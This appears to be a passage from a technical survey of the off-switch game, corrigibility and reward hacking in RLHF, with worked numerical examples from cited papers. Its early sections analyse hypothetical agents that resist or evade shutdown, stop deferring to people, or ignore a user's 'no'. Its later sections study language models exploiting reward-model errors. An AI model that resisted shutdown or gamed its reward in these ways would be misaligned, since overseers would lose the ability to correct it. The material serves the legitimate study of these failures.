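This incentive is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as high as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive is again the value of information, with the person's decision taking the place of an answer to a question. A robot that thought the switch was triggered at random would have no such incentive, because a random shutdown carries no information about U.

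For a normal belief with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With a mean of 0.5, Δ is about 0.20 when σ is 1, but only 0.000000005 when σ is 0.1. The second robot still has a reason to defer, but almost anything could outweigh it.

### A small rate of human error

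Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, however much is at stake. Deferring is then better than acting only if

ε < Δ / (μ + 2Δ)

People who follow the Boltzmann formula make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ equals σ² times the average sensitivity of the person's decision to U, minus |μ| times the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot's belief about U is normally distributed, this implies that the robot should defer when the person's β is greater than 2|μ|/σ².

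The table applies both rules to a robot whose belief has a mean of 0.5:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive with a perfect human | Highest error rate ε for deferring | Lowest β for deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 | 22% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.042 | 7% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.0021 | 0.4% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.000000005 | 1 in 90 million | 100 |

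If people make the wrong decision 1% of the time, the first two robots defer and the last two act without asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer might be misleading, because she might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

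An agent may also ask without deferring to the answer. If 2% of answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but he will book the hotel even if she says no. After a "no", there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and the booking is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. Rob is right to ignore her if his prior is right. But as Neth points out, the game was supposed to remove the need to get the details of the prior right.

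Even a small penalty for asking can make a robot stop deferring. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that the original result holds only if human feedback carries no penalty. The robot with a standard deviation of 0.1 would stop asking if each question subtracted a millionth of a point.

Neth adds that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is intractable in general, so real agents will approximate it. An agent that expects to update wrongly can have a reason to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can too, so the theorem does not cover BROIL, the planner that trades average reward against the worst cases. A robot that considered only its worst case would switch itself off rather than consult Alice, because a misheard "yes" could lead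 to a booking worth −10.

### How uncertain should a designer make the robot?

A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerating that uncertainty made them defer more but produce less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

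A single point estimate has the opposite fault. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is at best as good as acting alone, and any human error makes it worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend this result in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* to robots that learn from people's stated preferences. They prove that if people have limited rationality, a robot will remain under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about their utility.

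Benavoli and colleagues also point out that someone forced to choose between two answers they consider incomparable may pick differently on different days. The robot then infers that the person is unreliable and has less reason to defer, although the person made no mistake. Letting raters say that they can't compare the answers would remove this source of apparent error.

### Obedience with the wrong model

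In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns from a person's orders and chooses each time whether to follow them. They measured its obedience (how often it follows an order) and its "autonomy advantage" (the extra reward it earns compared with following every order).

If the robot's model is right, planning with the posterior mean is optimal and on average never does worse than blind obedience. The two do equally well only if the person's orders are always optimal. As the robot learns, its obedience falls until it follows only optimal orders. Less reliable people gain more from a disobedient robot in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

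A point estimate can be safer than the posterior mean when the robot's model is wrong. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, assuming the wrong β doesn't change its actions, because the error multiplies all its estimated reward weights by the same number. The posterior mean combines the orders with a prior, so the wrong β gives the orders too much or too little influence and can change the robot's actions. Maximum likelihood also makes the robot at least as obedient to the first order as any other estimate would, even when that order is a mistake, provided the limit on its weights is high enough.

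Leaving something the person cares about out of the reward function does more damage. Suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its reward function is a weight multiplied by speed. Fast is best if the weight is positive and slow is best if it is negative, so the car never has a reason to prefer medium. If the owner orders medium speed because it balances travel time against noise, the car will treat the order as a mistake.

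In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often a reward function fitted to a single order would have led to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this raised the reward of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

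### A sign error that makes the switch useless

Being uncertain isn't enough if every hypothesis approves of the action. In Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a robot can choose a risky action or a safe one. The right choice depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function:

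| | Reward if θ = 0 | Reward if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot has the correct odds for θ and can learn about it from the person's orders. But it expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54 points, depending on θ, so nothing it learns about θ makes the safe action or shutting down look better, and it ignores the order to shut down. In the off-switch formula, its incentive to defer is zero, and any chance of human error makes that incentive negative.

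In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Losing 50 points in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. No action is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person orders.

Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to shut down when told to. The person orders the safe action first, then a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it does, which again leads to the large loss.

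Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, robots that work correctly also shut themselves down and do nothing useful. If it equals the reward the robot expects from continuing, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch brings a small penalty, but avoids the switch when doing so brings a small gain.

The test with ten orders can also fail. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then always carries out the bad version. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The rest of the system would also need to have no incentive to disable the module.

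### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid oversight even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

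| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant instead runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type, the user can infer from a request that the code is the newer type, and the average rises to 1.75.

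If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer without losing reward. But in some of their examples, giving the user more information or letting the assistant send a limited message makes the assistant defer less often.

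In these examples, the assistant serves the user well as the payoffs define it. Garber and colleagues consider its avoidance of shutdown a concern because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. They say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers to people because it still has to learn their preferences may stop deferring once it has learned them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which presents an objection associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a capable agent may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

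Suppose people reach for the off switch, and the agent concludes that one of two remaining utility functions must be right, with even odds. A compromise plan would score 40 out of 100 under either function. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue what they want and score 60, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the agent could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is right, and then score 95. An agent that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown now.

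An agent can also stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Once no observation could distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, the agent acts on their mean and has no reason to consult people, however wide its posterior is.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people, but that would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect the right goal, and if their behaviour does, the agent can learn the goal by watching them.

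### Is the agent wrong to resist?

One reply is that an agent with a correct prior and likelihood would be right to resist shutdown. If the true utility function is among its hypotheses and it interprets the evidence properly, it refuses shutdown only when it expects staying on to be better for people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A commenter on michaelcohen's post about information gain also doubts that fully updated deference is the main problem.

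Arbital accepts much of this. If designers could write a prior that reliably led to the right values, they could let the agent update and improve itself as fast as it liked. But Arbital objects that nobody knows how to write such a prior. The two sides therefore largely agree that the weakness lies in the prior and the likelihood, but disagree about whether uncertainty is still useful when those are wrong.

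Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. If all its hypotheses about human preferences are about colour, it has a reason to ask which colour people like, but no answer can lead it to conclude that they don't want the paperclips. Designers want an off switch largely to protect against mistakes like this, and uncertainty among the wrong hypotheses doesn't provide that protection.

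Supporters can still argue that uncertainty is useful for a while. An agent may have much left to learn, and research on human choice might improve the likelihood function in the meantime. Designers could also let the agent learn before deployment, inspect what it has learned, and keep some uncertainty for whatever they missed. This is a reasonable case for using a posterior as a temporary safeguard, but it depends on people finding the errors before the agent becomes too confident to accept correction.

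### What a shutdown request can change

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to shut down is evidence that should make an agent take the possibility of catastrophe more seriously, so an agent that would normally keep running may shut down when asked. Thorstad considers the claim that an agent will ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe much stronger than the claim that it won't always do what people want.

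How much a shutdown request changes the agent's mind depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose continuing is worth 1 point normally and −1,000 in a catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. People request a shutdown in 99% of catastrophic cases and 1% of others. A request multiplies the agent's estimated odds of catastrophe by 99, so the agent shuts down if those odds were above 1 to 99,000 before the request.

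This works for an agent that has kept a little doubt, but not for one that has become falsely certain. In the earlier chatbot example, the hypothesis that ranked the safe answer higher ended with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. If that were the agent's probability of catastrophe here, it would shut down only after more than 20 independent requests. Carey's faulty robot would never shut down, because it has no hypothesis under which the risky action is bad.

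Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be badly confused about human preferences must defend that assumption. Carey's example shows only that such confusion is possible. The results on wrong models of how people choose give a more general reason to expect it, but they don't establish how common it would be in capable systems.

### How long the incentive lasts

Even with a correct model, the incentive to defer can disappear quickly. Suppose the robot's belief about an action starts with a standard deviation of 1, and each observation of the person is as informative as a reading of U with normal noise of standard deviation 1. After n observations, the belief's standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). If the mean stays at 0.5, the four rows of the first table correspond to 0, 3, 15 and 99 observations. The lowest β at which the robot still defers rises by 1 with each observation, so a person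 whose reliability stays the same will eventually lose the power to correct it.

That decline is justified if the robot is right about the action. Its uncertainty can return when it meets a new kind of action or a feature that its data don't cover, as long as its prior gives some probability to the new case being harmful. A robot that keeps a posterior therefore defers to people early in learning and again in unfamiliar situations, if their answers are reliable enough to improve on its own judgement.

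A posterior that narrows too fast ends this period early. For example, a robot's evidence might warrant a standard deviation of 0.5, but the robot arrives at 0.25 because its rater repeats each answer four times and it treats the repeats as new evidence. If people make the wrong decision 2% of the time, the robot should defer, but it acts alone. On average, this scores only 0.03 points less than deferring would. But the action is harmful 16% of the time, compared with the robot's estimate of 2.3%, and nobody gets the chance to stop it.

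## How much reward hacking do ensembles of reward models prevent?

Language model training usually cannot pause for human feedback, so if the reward model overrates some kinds of answer, training tends to make them more common. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. A natural precaution is to replace the single reward model with an ensemble.

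### The damage from one reward model

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track how the gold score, which stood in for true quality, changed as the proxy score rose.

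They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold score followed simple curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

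Here a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly that gain reverses. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning loses it at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

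Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and that later research found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model.

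The usual KL penalty did not solve the problem. In these experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the original model was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training, as Anthropic did in 2022. If they do this k times, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. At the distance where the gain from a single run peaks, two rounds would raise the total gain by 69% and ten would more than triple it. These figures are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that a and b stay the same in every round.

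Some errors in a proxy reduce the gain in true quality without reversing it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both have a variance of 1. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, 2 points above the mean in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

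### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and ensembles of five reward models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time.

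All five members learned from the same data, including the flipped labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. Taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, while taking the mean prevented it only with clean labels. These gains are relative to the average single reward model after the full search, so they include the benefit of avoiding damage that a developer could also have avoided by stopping earlier.

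Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which had no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly. A KL penalty discourages any departure from the initial policy, while a variance penalty mainly discourages outputs on which the reward models disagree.

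The spread of scores within the ensemble also suggests that training was exploiting the errors of individual members. With flipped labels, training on the mean increased the variance among the five scores about 2.5 times, while training with a variance penalty increased it by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were about as large as the language model, and when they had more training data. The study used one dataset, and most of its reinforcement-learning results come from a single random seed.

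*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal et al., 2023) examined how the members of an ensemble should differ. It found that optimising a language model against one reward model may not improve its score under another trained on the same preference comparisons. Both reward models fit the comparisons, and the language model had exploited peculiarities of the one it was optimised against.

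They then compared two kinds of ensemble, using both reinforcement learning and reranking of sampled answers. In one kind, the members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In the other, each member also had its own pretraining, the first stage in which a network learns from general text. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining did better than those without it.

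A developer can fine-tune five copies of an existing network with fairly little computing, but pretraining five networks takes far more. Even separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member, and no rule for combining scores can remove an error that all the members share.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p, such as equal weight on each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary tries to lower the expected reward by shifting probability to the low scores, but pays a price of κ for each unit of KL divergence between its distribution Q and p. The answer's pessimistic score is

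min over Q of { E_Q[r] + κ · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −κ · log E_p[exp(−r/κ)]

When κ is very large, the adversary barely changes the probabilities, so the score is close to the mean. As κ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ, which is the variance penalty.

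Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| Price κ | Exact pessimistic score | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −126.8 |

At κ = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%. The average falls to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives −0.46. The bell-curve version is close to the exact score when κ is large, but at κ = 0.25 it falls below −2, the lowest score any member gave, which no weighting of the ten reward models could produce.

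Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when κ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, and with five members the estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set κ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the language model, so that developers don't have to choose the variance weight separately. Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01 in reinforcement learning. Setting κ to 0.01 would have raised their variance weight to 50, which produces the −126.8 in the last row of the table. Hahami and colleagues say that κ and the KL coefficient need not be equal, but they ran no experiments to find out which values work.

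### Reasons for pessimism

Suppose all ten reward models give a second answer a score of 1. A developer who trusts the ten models equally and wants the highest expected reward should prefer the disputed answer, whose mean score is 1.2. But the pessimistic formula ranks the second answer higher whenever κ is below about 7. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this argument, since the penalty is the same whichever reward model is right.

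The formula cannot justify pessimism either, because it has an optimistic version, κ · log E_p[exp(r/κ)]. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning, which treats training as inference about which answers are likely to be optimal. At κ = 1, it scores the disputed answer at 1.78, well above the mean. The pessimistic version comes from assuming an adversary, so the case for using it depends on whether anything in reward learning behaves like one.

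Optimisation itself causes some reward hacking, because a search for high scores also finds scores that are too high by mistake. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across answers. A familiar answer has a proxy score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar one has a proxy score of 3 with an error variance of 4. The formula for independent noise gives expected true qualities of 1.6 and 0.6, so choosing the answer with the higher proxy score means choosing the one with the lower expected quality.

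This is a good reason to distrust uncertain high scores even without any aversion to risk. A correct posterior mean already includes the adjustment, so ranking by it selects the familiar answer. An ensemble's mean score usually doesn't include it, because each reward model is fitted by maximum likelihood, with no prior to pull uncertain scores towards the average. Penalising disagreement between the models is a rough substitute for that prior. It works for high scores, where the optimiser is searching, but it lowers uncertain low scores further, whereas a correct posterior would raise them towards the average.

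Coste and colleagues' best-of-n results fit this account. Averaging the reward models' scores was enough to prevent overoptimisation when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were flipped and the models disagreed much more.

Pessimism also makes sense when the errors are known to lean in one direction. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* is about reward models that estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer. These models are often trained on labels from a strong model's attempts to finish the solution, so they overestimate a weaker model's chance of success. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to the lower-scoring members of an ensemble, using the same exponential factor as Hahami and colleagues' adversary.

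In a test on four sets of visual reasoning problems, the method picked the best of 16 solutions. Removing the shift lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The differences are small, roughly the size of the variation between training runs, but all four were in the same direction.

A developer may also be pessimistic because one terrible answer does more harm than many slightly better answers do good. If the rewards reflect the size of that harm, the mean already accounts for it. If they don't, a penalty may help, but only when at least one reward model gives the terrible answer a low reward. However, Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking the minimum reward can work worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

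### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of five full reward models needs five times as much computing to score each answer as a single model does. Pan, Yang and colleagues consider this prohibitive for large language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026). They name GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini as systems that rely heavily on human-feedback training, and describe current reward models as producing a single score with no indication of its reliability. This description of common practice does not come from the companies that built those systems.

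Ensemble members can share most of their network to save computing. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on one shared model with 1.3 billion parameters reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. Both ensembles did better than a single reward model. The shared model also needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three.

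Another is weight averaging, which merges several trained reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The merged model gives exactly the members' mean score if they differ only in a linear output layer, and approximately that score in deeper networks. For the disputed answer, it would return only a single score of about 1.2. That score doesn't show that two of the ten models gave the answer low scores, so it can't support a penalty on disagreement.

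In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared weight averaging with ensembles in reinforcement learning. Their method trains a reward model with eight "experts", parallel copies of some of the network's layers. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the others. The method then merges the experts into a single network. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that used four or six routed experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than both WARM, an established weight-averaging method, and ensembles of four reward models under any of the three rules. These versions' gold scores still fell after peaking.

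That comparison has two weaknesses. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. The single reward model was also a poor baseline. On one test of helpfulness, it picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, compared with about 55% for the ensembles.

A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty with one network instead of several. The main network turns an answer into a list of features h, and the final layer sums them with weights w to give the score. The method keeps a Gaussian distribution over w, with covariance matrix S, rather than a single set of weights. The variance of an answer's score is hᵀSh.

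For example, suppose that, given the comparisons, the weight of a common feature has a variance of 0.01 and the weight of a rare one has a variance of 1. An answer with three units of the common feature then has a standard deviation of 0.3, while an answer with one unit of the common feature and two of the rare one has a standard deviation of about 2. The reward model needs to process each answer only once. Because the posterior is a bell curve, the variance penalty is exactly Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic score. The Laplace approximation gives the same kind of bell curve when developers apply it to this layer alone.

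### Ensembles against the methods of 2026

Many developers now train language models with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so one inflated score can affect the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9, so training makes the good answer less likely.

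Their reward model outputs a range for each score, which they calibrate on held-out data, and training gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. On three preference datasets, they report less reward hacking than with standard training.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work with an ordinary reward model instead. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights of the output layer would have to move before an answer crossed its group's average:

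Δ = |score − group average| / ‖h − average h‖

Training multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. For an answer that scores above its group's average, Δ is that margin divided by the distance of the answer's features from the group's average. With ε = 0.1, an answer half a point above average with ordinary features (distance 1) keeps 80% of its influence. If its features are four times as far from the average, it keeps only 20%. If Δ is below ε, the factor is negative and training makes the answer less likely, even though it scored above average.

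Ono and colleagues compared this method with plain reinforcement learning, a three-member ensemble with a variance penalty, and AdvPO, a 2024 method that estimates uncertainty from the last layer. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold judge preferred to human-written ones:

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Plain | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
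| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16 | 21 | 6 | 47 | 60 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27 | 67 | 60 | 58 | 66 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25 | 64 | 38 | 69 | 72 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 90 | 91 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 38 | 27 | 38 | 36 | 49 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 48 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 51 |

The ensemble did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all four summary tasks. On the two instruction tasks, plain reinforcement learning made the model worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage, but the model ended up no better than before training.

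These results are much less favourable to ensembles than Coste and colleagues' were, partly because the comparison was different. Ono and colleagues compared one large reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones of similar total size, while Coste and colleagues compared one reward model with an ensemble of five, each the same size as the single one. Still, using larger reward models in Ono and colleagues' ensemble did not improve its results on the smallest summary model. Some of the ensemble's results also come from a single training run.

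SignCert-PO was not always the best method either. Another method, BSPO, reached 78% on summaries with Qwen 1.5B. With a very small KL penalty, SignCert-PO's gold score collapsed just as it did under plain reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues also used the gold judge to choose the settings for every method, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to output a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another, and penalises the distribution for departing from a uniform prior. With the penalty at full strength, the best estimate of the probability that the preferred answer wins is two-thirds after one label. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69 points, whereas maximum likelihood would give an infinite gap.

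*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer with a list of non-negative factors and uses a prior under which most factors count for little or nothing. The method infers a distribution over the factors and their weights. The aim is to stop the reward model from relying on incidental features such as length.

In one comparison, they trained reward models based on a language model with 2 billion parameters and tested how often each predicted the preferred answer:

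| Training comparisons | Single reward model | Ensemble | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |

The ensemble improved accuracy by about 1 percentage point and the Bayesian model by about 5. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 with the single reward model to 0.12. Duan and colleagues credit the prior for much of this, so the result is evidence for the benefit of better assumptions about the reward at least as much as for the benefit of tracking uncertainty.

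They also had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the original model and one from the model after reinforcement learning with the Bayesian reward model. On average, the experts preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%, and called the rest ties. The comparison didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian method.

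## What can disagreement among reward models not reveal?

An ensemble of five reward models can still represent only one hypothesis. In the earlier chatbot example, accuracy and citations always occurred together, so training left the difference between their weights at its starting value. Suppose a developer makes five copies of a pretrained network that starts with a weight on citations 0.6 points higher than its weight on accuracy, and random changes to each copy shift that difference by about 0.1. After fine-tuning, all five models score an inaccurate answer with invented citations about 0.6 points above an accurate answer without citations. The models disagree about this difference by only about 0.1 points, although its posterior has a standard deviation of 1.41.

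Training each copy on a different sample of the comparisons would not help, because accuracy and citations occur together in every sample.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem by splitting each model's error in two. In a simple version, model j gives an answer the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is an error of model j alone. The errors are independent of each other and average zero across the possible answers to a prompt. For an ensemble of J models,

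Variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. Averaging reduces only the individual error, and disagreement measures only the individual error. Low disagreement can therefore accompany a bad ensemble, and high disagreement a good one:

| Five models | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
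|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different mistakes | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mostly the same mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The individual models are equally accurate in both rows. A developer who judged the ensembles by their disagreement would trust the second more, even though its mean score has more than four times the error variance.

More careful analysis of the scores cannot solve this. Take any function h of the answer that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

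(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error that they all share. For example, suppose all five models in an ensemble give long answers high scores. People may really value length, or they may not care about it and all five models may be biased towards it. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is the disagreement. To distinguish between them, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

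### How many models is an ensemble worth?

If ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors and σ² is the error variance of one model, the error variance of the mean is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

The variance of the mean is 0.6σ² for five models with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.2σ² for five independent models. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of independent models, which is J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] for J models with correlation ρ. The five correlated models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to 1.98. Adding more models could never raise the effective number above 2, because half of each model's error variance is shared and doesn't average out.

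### What a search does with the remaining error

Suppose a language model writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. The amount by which this score overstates the answer's quality cannot exceed the largest error among the K answers. If v is the error variance of the mean, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K)

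The proof uses the fact that, for any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all K answers. The largest error is therefore at most (log K)/λ + λv/2 on average, and setting λ to √(2 log K / v) gives the bound.

The table shows the bound for the best of 100 answers, in standard deviations of one model's error. The last two columns give exact averages for the case where true quality also has a variance of 1 and everything follows a bell curve:

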